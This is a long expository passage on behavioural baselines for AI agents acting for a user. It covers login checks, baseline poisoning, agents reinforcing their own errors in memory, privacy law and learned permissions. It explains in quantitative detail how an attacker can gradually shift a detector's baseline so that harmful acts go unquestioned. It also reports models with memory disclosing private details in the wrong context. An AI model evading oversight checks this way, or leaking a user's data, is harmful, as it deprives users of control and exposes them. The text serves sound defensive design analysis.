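The researchers simulated three kinds of attacker, all of whom had the correct password. The least informed logged in from a random part of the world. The second knew the victim's country, and the third also knew the victim's city and usual browser and device. To block 99.0% of the best-informed attackers, the service had to question the typical student once every 12 logins. For 99.5% it was once every six logins, and for 99.9% once every 2.4. Against the least informed attackers, the service could reach the highest level of protection without questioning the typical student at all.

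The last few tenths of a point of protection therefore burden honest users far more than the first 99 percentage points. These figures are medians, so some students had to answer more often. No student reported a real break-in, so the detection rates depend entirely on how realistic the simulated attackers were.

A cruder method, which counts how many features exactly match an earlier login, was harder to control. After a tiny change in its threshold, it blocked 75% of well-informed attackers instead of 98%. The method has so few possible scores that many logins share one, and moving the threshold past that score lets them all through.

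The later study by Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at a service run by Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. It confirmed that a service can block more than 99% of simulated attacks while rarely questioning honest users, although how often users were questioned depended strongly on how often they logged in. Wiefling and colleagues also found that adding data about past attacks to the score was risky, and advised services to use such data with caution or not at all.

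### Why logins are easier than insiders

These experiments involved different attackers, so their detection rates are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons why a baseline works better at login than for finding insiders.

A login check only has to decide whether the person with the password is the account holder. Someone who has stolen a password usually connects from the wrong network or device, and has to find out the right ones and imitate them. An insider has her own desk, computer and password, and most of what she does is her normal work. In the October 2012 scenario, the inserted actions made up only about half a percent of each thief's activity that month. Each action might have been legitimate in another context, and the logs often lacked the information needed to judge this, such as who was working on which project.

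Asking is also much easier at login. Ines can enter a code in a few seconds without being accused of anything. An employer who suspects an employee of theft has to investigate her, which takes an analyst's time and may do lasting damage to an innocent person's working life. Asking her whether she meant to copy the files wouldn't settle the matter, because a thief would also say yes.

Finally, a login check produces a result immediately. If Ines enters the code, the service lets her in and adds the hotel network to her history, so it is less likely to require a code again. A thief who can't enter the code never reaches the account. An insider investigation, by contrast, may take weeks and end without a clear answer, which leaves the employer with little to learn from and no way to undo the theft.

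An AI agent working in its user's account resembles the insider in most of these respects. It has permission to be there, and any overreach may be a small part of a day of otherwise proper work. A login check would not detect Ines's assistant sending a confidential file to the wrong client. But the assistant has an advantage over an employer looking for thieves, because it can ask Ines a narrow question before sending the file ("Send the Hartley contract to this new address?"). She can answer in seconds, and unlike the suspected employee, she has no reason to lie.

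## Shifting a baseline little by little

A baseline that is updated as the principal's habits change is vulnerable to baseline poisoning, because each accepted act becomes part of the evidence for judging the next one.

Suppose Ines's assistant pays a shop's bills without asking, as long as each is no more than 1.2 times the largest recent one. The largest so far is €100, so the limit is €120. If the shop charges €120, the limit rises to €144, and a bill for €144 raises it to €173. If every bill is at the limit, the tenth will be €619, or 1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6.2 times the original €100, and the assistant will never have asked Ines. If the assistant instead compared every bill with the largest one before a fixed date, the tenth could be no more than €120. The ten bills would total €1,200 under the fixed limit and about €3,115 under the moving one.

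The bookkeeper raised his spending on supplies from £50 to £80 in the same way, but his employer noticed the first excess. Ines may notice nothing, because she takes the assistant's silence to mean that all is well.

### How far a moving average can be pushed

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much an attacker can achieve against a simple detector that security researchers have often used. The detector treats each act as a point whose coordinates are its features. It keeps the average *c* of *n* past points and accepts a new point *x* if its distance from *c* is no more than a fixed radius *r*. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it then updates the average:

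*c*′ = *c* + (*x* − *c*) / *n*

An accepted point lies at most *r* from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most *r*/*n*. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the method and current baseline, and can add acts but not alter old ones. They measure how far the centre has shifted towards the act the attacker wants accepted after *i* acts by the attacker, and express this shift, *D*, in multiples of the radius.

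| What the detector remembers | Share of new acts from the attacker | Shift in radii |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) |
| A fixed number of acts, *n* | All | up to *i*/*n* |
| A fixed number of acts, *n* | A fraction *ν* | on average, at most *ν*/(1 − *ν*) |

Suppose the assistant has 50 payments on record, averaging €100, and accepts anything within €30 of the average. For it to accept €190, the average must rise to €160, an increase of €60, or twice the allowed margin.

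If the assistant remembers everything, the record keeps growing and each new payment shifts the baseline less. The attacker needs at least 320 payments, and the record must grow to about 2.7 times its size for each further radius the baseline moves. This is strong protection, but it slows honest changes just as much.

With a fixed memory of 50 payments, every payment has the same influence, so 100 payments are enough, and moving the centre by each further radius takes only 50 more. Kloft and Laskov concluded that such a detector is not secure against someone who controls all the new data. Discarding the oldest act or a random one does not help. They also tried discarding the old act most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety, but the centre still moved steadily. With many features, it moved faster than under the simple update.

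The bound is much more reassuring when the attacker's share of the acts is limited, because it does not grow with time. The attacker's acts push the centre outwards by up to one radius, weighted by *ν*, while honest acts pull it back by the distance it has already moved, weighted by 1 − *ν*. These effects balance when the centre has moved *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the payments can shift Ines's average by about €3.30, however long he continues. To shift it by two radii, he would have to supply two thirds of the payments.

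This bound assumes that honest acts still cluster around the old average and that the detector still accepts them. Once the centre has moved so far that the detector rejects honest acts, those acts no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov add a limit *α* on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds *α*, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. The bound becomes (*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)). For *ν* = 10% and *α* = 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, slightly above the original 0.111.

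In tests of the theory on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, the attacker needed to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the attack. These shares are low because the attacks were already close to normal, so the centre had to move by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii. For one attack, the formula predicted a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

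A share of 15% may be hard to reach on a busy website, where requests come from thousands of strangers. The shop in Ines's example reaches it easily, since it sends all the bills in that baseline. A separate baseline for each payee is more precise than one for all her spending, but it lets a single payee supply all the data.

### Is poisoning hard or easy?

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that it was hard to shift a detector's baseline gradually. They studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then try to reconstruct them. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests an anomaly. Operators of industrial plants retrain such detectors because equipment and processes change, so an attacker who controls a sensor can try to influence what the detectors learn.

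On artificial signals, the attacker could train the detector to accept small distortions, but sometimes needed more false data than there was genuine training data. The attacker could not train it to accept larger distortions without triggering an alert on either the false data or normal readings. The researchers then tried ten attacks recorded at a small research water treatment plant in Singapore. None worked at full strength. Four succeeded after the researchers weakened them, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and a stricter threshold stopped the fourth. It makes physical sense that the extra sensors helped, since a false water level is harder to pass off as normal when the detector also monitors the flow into the tank.

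The same two researchers, with a third, largely reversed this optimistic finding within the year. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported that with unlimited time they could make the detector accept almost any target on artificial signals, up to a limit built into the network's output. All seven of the water plant attacks they tried succeeded in at least some settings, several after a single poisoned sample. One of the seven had failed in the first study when the model included four sensors, but now succeeded against a model with the same four. The researchers also changed how they simulated the attacks and retrained the detector, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

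Both studies gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, which few real attackers would have. The second also found that many attacks on artificial signals needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set. Supplying that much data could take so long that the plant may change or an operator may notice. I would not rely on these obstacles to protect a household account, where nobody is watching full time and ten bills may be enough to shift the baseline.

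*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether detectors could use the growing errors in simulated robots' predictions to detect gradual corruption of what the robots observed. This is sometimes relevant to shifting a baseline little by little, but the paper did not measure that. Drift below a certain rate went undetected for the whole run, while slightly faster drift almost always set off the detector. No detector caught drift that swung back and forth, at any strength tested. A one-legged robot often fell over before any detector reacted.

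These detectors compared new errors with a baseline fixed before the drift began, so the drift could not alter the baseline. The result shows that a detector can miss a harmful change even when its baseline is fixed. This matters less for payments, where a limit of €120 bounds the harm of each payment it allows, than where a small departure can do great damage, such as one wrong digit in an account number.

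Security software that keeps learning has to stay current without letting an attacker gradually shift its baseline. *Whetstones* (2026), which tests defences against adaptive malware, warns that a moving average may dilute an attack of one action an hour so much that it falls below the threshold. It also says that long-term use requires periodic retraining. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that replays old data to avoid forgetting it, and acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

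### When the agent's own acts become the principal's habits

A baseline can go wrong in the same way without an attacker. Ines's assistant keeps sending her brother €300 a month after she has decided to stop. If the assistant records these transfers as her behaviour and remembers only the last 24, half of the transfers on record will be its own mistakes after a year. After two years they all will be, but the record will look as regular as before.

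The agent's share of the new acts corresponds to *ν* in Kloft and Laskov's bound, and it grows as the principal delegates more. At 90%, the bound is nine radii, which is far too loose to protect anyone. The baseline will usually drift much less than that because the agent isn't trying to move it, but few of the principal's own acts remain to correct the drift.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents learn from their own errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three AI agents a memory of past tasks to consult when they met similar ones. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often each agent succeeded, depending on what it added to its memory.

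| Added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything the agent did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Acts that an AI model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Acts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though for network attacks the difference was negligible. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored answer, including its errors. Strict checking helped all three agents. Checking by an AI model helped much less reliably, and with it the driving agent did worse than it would have with its original memory.

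The strict check stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each act with a known correct answer. No such answer exists for a principal's wishes, so an agent can check its acts against them only by asking her.

Errors can also survive an attempt to remove them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that infer general rules from their past acts. A faulty rule leads to faulty acts, which the agent stores and may later use to infer the same rule again, even after the rule has been deleted. Suppose Ines's assistant wrongly concludes that she likes express delivery and orders it for two months. Deleting that conclusion does little good, because the assistant may infer it again from the express orders still on record.

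The links Wang and colleagues found between earlier and later faulty rules fit this explanation but do not prove it. Their own design keeps the record of acts but produces new guidance for each task, which it then discards. In eight of nine settings, it had the highest success rate of the four memory designs they compared. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem, because errors can still return through the stored acts.

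For delegated authority, the better remedy is to store the principal's acts and the agent's acts separately. Ines's own payments are evidence of what she wants, but a payment the assistant made shows only what it thought she wanted. Her failure to object adds little unless she knew about the payment, as the Arkansas court held about the insurance agent's superiors. Separate records also make it possible to undo a mistake. If Ines discovers the transfers to her brother, the assistant needs to find every act it took on the assumption behind them and anything it inferred from those acts.

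Each entry should therefore show who decided on the act, who carried it out, and whether the principal approved it beforehand. An act she specifically requested can count as hers even if the agent carried it out. One she approved with a quick tap should count for less, because people readily approve prompts.

Successful delegation leaves the principal's own record out of date. If the assistant has done all of Ines's grocery shopping for two years, her last independent choices are two years old. The assistant therefore has to ask her occasionally what she still wants, even when nothing looks unusual.

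### What the defences cost

The next table applies different defences to the shop in the first example, which sends one bill a week. The second column gives the largest bill that, after ten weeks, the assistant would pay without asking Ines, if the shop always charged as much as it could without prompting a question. The last two columns assume that no one is cheating, that Ines's weekly bill rises permanently from €100 to €150 or €200, and that she confirms every bill the assistant asks about.

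| How the limit of 1.2 times the largest bill changes | Largest bill after ten weeks | Questions in a year, honest rise to €150 | Questions in a year, honest rise to €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every bill | €619 | 1 | 1 |
| Never (fixed reference period) | €120 | 52 | 52 |
| After every bill, but by at most 50% a year | €180 | 1 | 52 |
| Once every four weeks | €173 | 4 | 4 |
| Only after a bill that Ines has confirmed | €120 | 1 | 1 |
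| After every bill, up to a ceiling of €250 | €250 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed reference period stops the gradual increase completely, but after a legitimate change to a bill, the assistant asks Ines about that bill every week. She would soon want to reset the period. If the new period uses her recent record, it includes any increase the shop has slipped in. With yearly resets, the shop could still raise its bills by 20% a year.

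If the total change is capped instead, the agent can adjust to modest changes with few questions, and Ines knows in advance how far the limit can move. A cap works less well for people whose lives change a lot at once, such as someone whose shopping doubles when their elderly mother moves in.

Slower updating only delays the climb. With a four-week interval, the shop reaches €619 in week 37 instead of week 10. The delay helps only if somebody reads the bank statements in the meantime. Honest customers also get more questions after every change.

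Confirmation looks best in the table only because Ines is assumed to read each question and answer correctly. If she approves everything, a shop can push the limit up by raising its bills gradually, and a rise of 20% on last week's bill rarely looks alarming. The question should therefore also compare the bill with bills from a fixed date, for example, "This bill is €300. In January your largest was €100." Gradual inflation is little problem, because with prices rising 3% a year, a €100 bill would pass €120 in the seventh year and prompt one question.

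It also matters which acts need confirmation before the baseline can learn from them. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes a 14-day baseline for logins that leaves out flagged acts until an expert clears them. In a test on real logs with staged intrusions, the detector flagged only 7 of the 60 user-days that contained an intrusion. The other 53 could enter the baseline as normal behaviour, a risk the paper acknowledges. Requiring confirmation of every login would close this gap, but a company has too many logins for anyone to confirm them all.

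Kloft and Laskov's safeguard suspends learning when false alarms rise, but honest changes in behaviour set off false alarms too. If Ines moved house, the assistant would go back to judging her by her old habits and stop learning just when it most needed to learn her new ones. A person would have to tell it that the change was genuine.

Kravchik and colleagues found that a stricter threshold made poisoning harder, and on the water plant data they could tighten it considerably before false alarms appeared. Household spending is much less regular than a water tank's readings, so there would probably be less room to tighten the threshold. Running two detectors together, one looking at short stretches of data and the other at long ones, also helped. For one target, an attacker needed eight poisoned samples against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against both together. An assistant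 could compare each bill with both last month's and last year's, although an honest change would then set off two alarms instead of one.

A limit that does not depend on history, such as a ceiling of €250 per bill, holds even if the whole record is false. It does not stop bills from climbing from €120 to €250, however, or limit how many the shop sends. Ines could also set a monthly limit on the shop's total. She would have to revise both figures when her needs changed, and if she set them high to avoid the trouble, the shop could charge more without exceeding them. Unlike the baseline, though, these limits change only when Ines decides to change them.

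## The privacy cost of keeping a behavioural record

Most fixes for a faulty baseline make the record behind it longer or more detailed, for example by noting who decided on each act or by keeping payees for more than a year. Anyone who gets hold of the record can then learn more about Ines.

### What the record would contain

A bank can look for fraud using mostly payment records, but an assistant that also answers email, shares files and books travel needs a baseline of normal behaviour for each of those activities.

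| Data | What the agent could check | What else the data might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Whether the amount and recipient are usual | Debts, medical treatment, gambling, political donations |
| Messages | Whether Ines normally sends this person such files | Quarrels, diagnoses, job applications |
| Places | Whether she is at home or travelling | Where she works, worships and spends the night |
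| Hours | Whether she is usually active at this time | Sleep, shift work, unemployment |
| Contacts | Whether the recipient is new | Her family, her doctor, people she no longer speaks to |

A baseline is also meant to make changes in behaviour easy to find. Illness, pregnancy and divorce all change what people buy, where they go and whom they write to. A list of the acts the assistant classed as unusual would show roughly when Ines's life changed and how, and a stranger could read it much faster than her bank statements.

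### Who has the data already, and who else could get it

Other companies already hold most of this information. Ines's bank has her payments and her email provider has her messages, and deleting the assistant's copy would not delete theirs. If the bank builds a baseline from its own records for its own fraud checks, the extra loss of privacy is small. The same is largely true if Google, which already stores a user's Gmail messages, lets Gemini consult them.

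This objection is much weaker when a separate company runs the assistant, because that company receives data it did not have before and can combine them. A bank learns little from a €90 payment to a medical centre. A company that also sees a calendar entry for a specialist and an email containing test results may be able to infer a diagnosis. The added loss of privacy therefore depends on who newly receives the data and what else they hold.

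An employer who supplies the assistant may be able to read what it stores, including records of private errands. In a divorce, a court could order Ines or the provider to produce the record. Data theft is also a growing problem. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, received 6,167 notifications of personal data breaches in 2025, almost 10% more than the year before, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The notifications came from organisations including phone companies, ministries and sports federations, and the breaches often involved contractors. The figure counts notifications, not victims, so it doesn't show how likely any one person's data are to leak.

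A stolen baseline would be unusually useful to a fraudster. With Ines's card number he can try to pay for things, but with her baseline he could also work out which shops, amounts and hours raise no questions.

### How few purchases identify someone

A company that wants to reuse or share behavioural records may remove the names first. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, tested how much protection this gives. They studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, without names or account numbers. For each person, they picked a few purchases at random and checked whether anyone else in the data had made the same ones. If nobody else had, someone who knew about those purchases could find the person's record and read the rest.

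| What someone knows about each purchase | Purchases known | People singled out |
|---|---|---|
| The shop and the day | 4 | 90% |
| A group of 350 shops, a 15-day period and a rough price | 4 | Under 15% |
| A group of 350 shops, a 15-day period and a rough price | 10 | Over 80% |

Simple multiplication explains most of this. Suppose a busy supermarket serves 1,100 of 1.1 million cardholders on a given day, or one in 1,000. If people chose shops independently, only about one of those 1,100 would also have visited another equally busy shop on another given day. A third purchase would almost certainly rule out everyone except the person who made all three. In reality, neighbours tend to use the same shops, so it takes a few more purchases to identify someone.

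Prices make people easier to identify from their purchases. MIT News reported that three purchases with rough prices were enough to single out more than 90% of people. Making the data less precise helps only against someone who knows little about a person, but an assistant might see ten purchases in a week through its other tools.

Women and people with high incomes were easier to single out, and the best explanation the researchers found was how people divided their shopping among shops. This is awkward for baselines because users with distinctive habits were the hardest to impersonate in the masquerade tests, but such habits also make a person easier to identify.

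The study measured how many records were unique and did not try to put names to them. An attacker would still need to obtain the data and know about some of the person's purchases. The assistant's own record has Ines's name on it, so anyone with access to it already knows whose it is. The finding matters most if the provider removes the names and treats the data as safe to pass on. De Montjoye and colleagues expected browsing and travel records to be similarly easy to re-identify, though they did not test them.

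### Disclosure in the wrong setting

An agent can also reveal personal data without any theft, by including them in a message where they don't belong. Ines's landlord may need to know her salary, but not the diagnosis her doctor needs. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the people involved, the purpose and the norms of the setting.

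In 2025, Mireshghallah and colleagues published CIMemories, a test of whether AI models with memory respect such norms. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the researchers store a detailed profile of an invented person in the model's memory, then give the model a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels specify which stored details would be inappropriate to share in each task, such as medical history in a loan application.

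*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models had violation rates of up to 69%. The rate counts stored details, so it does not mean that 69% of messages contained a leak. The people in the study were invented, and newer models may do better or worse. Even a far lower rate would be a problem for an assistant that writes dozens of messages a day, because a disclosure, such as a diagnosis sent to a landlord, cannot be taken back once it has been read.

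Training a model to be more helpful can increase the privacy risk. *Privacy Collapse* describes a model that, after such training, mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A longer memory may also add to the risk. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that office assistants and tool-using agents broke rules more often with a memory than without one, and more often still as the memory grew, even when nobody was trying to trick them. The paper covers safety violations generally, so it is only indirect evidence about privacy. But in the office assistants, the cause was material from one context contaminating another, which is how private details would reach the wrong person.

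The same paper proposes a small monitor that uses what the agent has retrieved from memory to predict violations before the agent writes anything. The monitor caught most violations. To be practical, it must also avoid the usual excess of false alarms on harmless retrievals.

A baseline rule allows a simpler precaution, which is to keep the history out of the model's instructions. *PersistBench* (2026) follows the current practice of putting an assistant's long-term memories there. A separate program could instead hold Ines's history, score each proposed act and return only "usual" or "unusual" to the model that writes her letters. The model could still leak whatever it needs for the letter itself, but not the rest of her history.

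### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Software that profiles employees raises the same question of how much detail a company may keep. Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, gives each worker a scanner to record tasks such as shelving and packing items. The company stored the data from every scan and used them to calculate indicators of each worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains why the authority fined the company €32 million in December 2023.

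Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025. The trade publication PPC Land reported the outcome.

| What the company did | CNIL | Council of State |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagged shorter interruptions, of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
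| Kept all the indicators on every worker for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |
| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every pause, however short. But the court found that the indicator for fast scanning detected handling errors and did not set a pace of work. It also found that the idle-time indicator did not cover shorter pauses, and that the one for shorter interruptions covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks.

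The court agreed with the CNIL on retention. Amazon had said it needed the indicators to help workers, reassign them, plan shifts and assess performance, but had not shown why this required keeping every indicator for 31 days. The CNIL thought real-time data and a selection of totals, such as weekly ones, would be enough. The reduced fine also covered failings that Amazon did not contest, such as not properly informing temporary workers and letting several people share one account for the video surveillance software.

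The court therefore accepted what Amazon measured but not how long it kept the results. This is a problem for anyone building a baseline, which depends on past data. But the ruling did not make 31 days a general limit. The court compared the period with Amazon's stated purposes, and detecting unusual payments is a better reason to keep last month's data than deciding which worker needs help today. Fawcett and Provost needed 30 days of calls just to build a phone customer's profile. The provider of an assistant would still have to justify each kind of data separately, and it might struggle to explain why a check on payments requires two years of Ines's locations.

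### What European law requires

The fine was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict what someone does. A company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, must collect no more than that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. The Amazon case confirmed that the company has to prove it complies.

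A company also needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or its own legitimate interest. The CNIL's annual report sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people's rights must not be disproportionate. Checking payments for fraud could well meet all three. Using the same payments to train a model for other customers is harder to defend. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* reports a €7 million fine against two companies in the Fnac Darty retail group over an app that collected browsing histories without consent, partly to train a recommendation algorithm.

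People have the right to see their data, correct it, object to its use and have it erased. The CNIL acknowledges that these rights can be difficult to apply to AI models. A provider can easily delete one of Ines's payments from a list, but can't easily remove the payment's influence on a model that has already learned from it.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €825 million against Uber (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had neither properly informed the drivers nor provided adequate human review. Uber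 has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

Such protection can be slow. The fine came six years after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*.

A baseline rule is much easier to justify when an unusual score leads to a question rather than a penalty. An assistant that asks Ines to confirm a cello purchase is probably not making a significant decision about her. A bank might be making one if it automatically closes her account because her spending looks strange, and so might an employer that suspends her because her file transfers look strange.

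### People who never agreed

Ines can agree to let an assistant read her messages, but not on behalf of the people who wrote them. Her brother's money troubles appear in her record as payments of €300 a month and perhaps as two years of emails about his debts. He may not know that the assistant exists, so he is unlikely to ask what it stores about him.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so Ines may keep her brother's letters and look up what he wrote. That exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant, so if her brother asked the company to erase his data, it would have to weigh his request against Ines's interest in keeping her own correspondence.

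CNIL's *Aspiration de données* concerns Kaspr, a firm the CNIL fined €240,000. Kaspr sold a browser extension that gave its customers the contact details of non-customers whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, using a database built from LinkedIn and other websites. An assistant that reads Ines's email differs in an important way, because her brother sent her the emails himself. The case is a warning against turning users' address books into a product, but it doesn't settle what an assistant may remember about a correspondent.

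When family members share an account, a confirmation request can also reveal one person's activity to another. Suppose Ines and her husband share an assistant, and she pays for an appointment at a clinic she has never used. If the assistant asks whichever of them is online to confirm the unusual payment, it may tell her husband about an appointment she had not mentioned to him. The assistant should ask the person who started the action, and a shared baseline should not let either of them browse the other's history.

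A provider can reduce other people's exposure by storing less about them. To recognise that Ines often writes to her brother, the assistant needs to keep only his address and a count of messages, not what he wrote.

### Ways to keep less

An assistant could store the baseline and calculate its scores on Ines's phone. A simple baseline would lose no accuracy, because the same formula and data give the same score on a phone as on a server. Some methods, such as the LinkedIn login score, also need data on what is common among other people, but the provider can send everyone the same table of frequencies without learning anything about Ines. However, a small model on a phone may make more mistakes interpreting messages than a large one on a server. The bank and login studies did not compare phones with servers, so they don't show how many more mistakes, if any, the smaller model would make.

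A related design keeps the data on a server the person chooses. *Just four bits of credit card data can identify most anyone* (2015) describes work by de Montjoye, Pentland and others on a system in which researchers send questions and receive only the answers, such as average spending on petrol. A server holding a behavioural baseline could answer "usual" or "unusual". Someone who can ask unlimited questions can still learn a lot. If Ines's limit for a shop lies between €0 and €1,000, someone could find it to within about €1 with ten well-chosen questions. The server should therefore restrict who may ask and how often.

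A summary can replace much of the detail in a behavioural record. To calculate how many standard deviations a new bill is from the average, the assistant needs only the number of past bills *n*, their sum *A* and the sum of their squares *B*. The average is *A*/*n* and the standard deviation is √(*B*/*n* − (*A*/*n*)²). For 24 electricity bills averaging €90 with a standard deviation of €10, the assistant would store *n* = 24, *A* = 2,160 and *B* = 196,800, and could delete the bills without making the calculation less accurate.

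The card history that reduced BBVA's false alarms also consisted largely of summaries. This is good evidence that summaries are useful, but the test did not compare them with a model that used every past payment in full. The CNIL's view that weekly totals would have been enough for Amazon was a legal judgement about what managers needed, not a measurement.

Deleting the details has drawbacks. A designer who later wants to consider the time of day can't recover it from the totals. If Ines discovers that some payments were the assistant's mistakes, she will need her bank statements to subtract them. Deletion also doesn't always protect privacy, because a summary such as "€400 a month to a fertility clinic" can reveal as much as the individual payments.

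The accuracy lost by keeping records for a shorter time depends on how often the recorded event happens. If bills vary independently around a steady average with standard deviation *s*, the typical error in predicting the next bill from the average of *n* past ones is *s*√(1 + 1/*n*). With *s* = €10, that is about €14.10 after one monthly bill, €10.40 after twelve and €10.20 after 24, so the second year of data barely helps. But one month of data cannot show how much the bills vary, and less than a year misses seasonal changes and annual payments. A provider could keep records of grocery purchases for weeks and electricity bills for a year, then delete the details and retain only totals.

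BBVA's model did much worse without card history, which gives some idea of how much is lost by keeping no history at all, at least for card fraud. The result does not show how much would be lost by keeping three months instead of twelve.

Ines could also replace most of the history with a few standing rules that let the assistant pay six named companies up to €120 a month each and require it to ask about everything else. The assistant would pay her electricity bill and ask about the cello, as it did under the baseline. It would ask more often about harmless new payees, such as a bakery, and a rule that allowed the payments to her brother would be wrong until she changed it. The European fraud figures for listed payees do not measure how accurate such rules are, because nobody assigned the payments at random.

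Even a short list of payees can reveal that someone pays a clinic or a debt collector, but it contains far less than a record of years of messages and movements. Ines also knows what is on the list, because she wrote it. The assistant could fill gaps in the list by remembering her answers to its questions, which would require storing much less data than a record of everything she does.

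## AI agents that learn permissions from a user's earlier answers

Ines's answers to her assistant's requests are better evidence of what she allows it to do than anything in her bank statements. If the assistant could predict her next answer from a few hundred earlier ones, it could stop asking her about most things.

Coding agents already offer a crude version of learned permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an "always allow" option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and session-long permissions in GitHub's Copilot. A single click replaces many later decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent should stop asking about them. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose an agent that earns autonomy separately for each skill, as evidence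 builds up that it works the way the person directing it does.

A user who clicks "always allow" sets a standing rule, but an agent that stops asking because she has always said yes is inferring a permission she never stated. Whether that inference is right depends largely on how well her answers reflect what she wants.

### Predicting which data a user will share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a future personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. In each of 20 questions, the participant saw a task and decided which personal data the assistant could pass to which tool. The possible answers were "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" and "never share". Five of the questions included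 data that the task didn't need, because real agents also request unnecessary data.

Participants were not good at spotting unneeded data. When they mistook such data for necessary data, they agreed to share them about 78% of the time. A model that learned from these answers would repeat the mistake.

The researchers' prediction model combines a user's own decisions with those of similar users. A language model reads a short description of the user (age, education, attitudes to AI and privacy) and a list of her earlier decisions, each with the task, the tool, the kind of data and her answer. A separate program gives every user and every request a set of numbers, and adjusts them so that people who answered alike have similar numbers. It can then estimate how a user would answer a request that she has never seen but others have. If Ines has never decided whether a hotel may have her passport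 number, the program estimates her answer from the decisions of people whose other answers were similar to hers.

When the confidence of this estimate was high enough, as it was for about 35% of requests, the researchers added it to the language model's instructions as a further example. Adding the lower-confidence estimates as well made the predictions worse.

| What the model knew about the user's own decisions | Accuracy | Refused by the user but allowed by the model | Allowed by the user but refused by the model |
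|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 30.6% | about 34% |
| Answers to 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Answers to 4–16 queries | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Accuracy without any history was 66.9%, which is lower than a program that allowed every request would have scored. Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so that program would have been right 69% of the time. A person's age, education and general attitudes are evidently poor predictors of what she will share. Adding her answers to just one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

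With the full history, the model allowed about 350 of the 2,319 requests that users had refused, and refused about 780 of those they had allowed. About 7% of the permissions it granted went against the user's own answer. A wrong refusal leads only to a question or an unfinished task, but a wrong permission can send someone's passport number to a company that may keep it.

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these made up only 25.9% of the decisions. An assistant that relied only on them would spare the user about a quarter of the questions and get about one in 18 of those decisions wrong.

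That quarter is a share of only the easier cases, because the researchers counted only "always" and "never" in order to have clear answers to test against. On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%, so in more than half of cases they wanted the assistant to ask again. The researchers didn't test the model on those requests, and arguably no prediction would be right, because the users had said they wanted to keep deciding for themselves.

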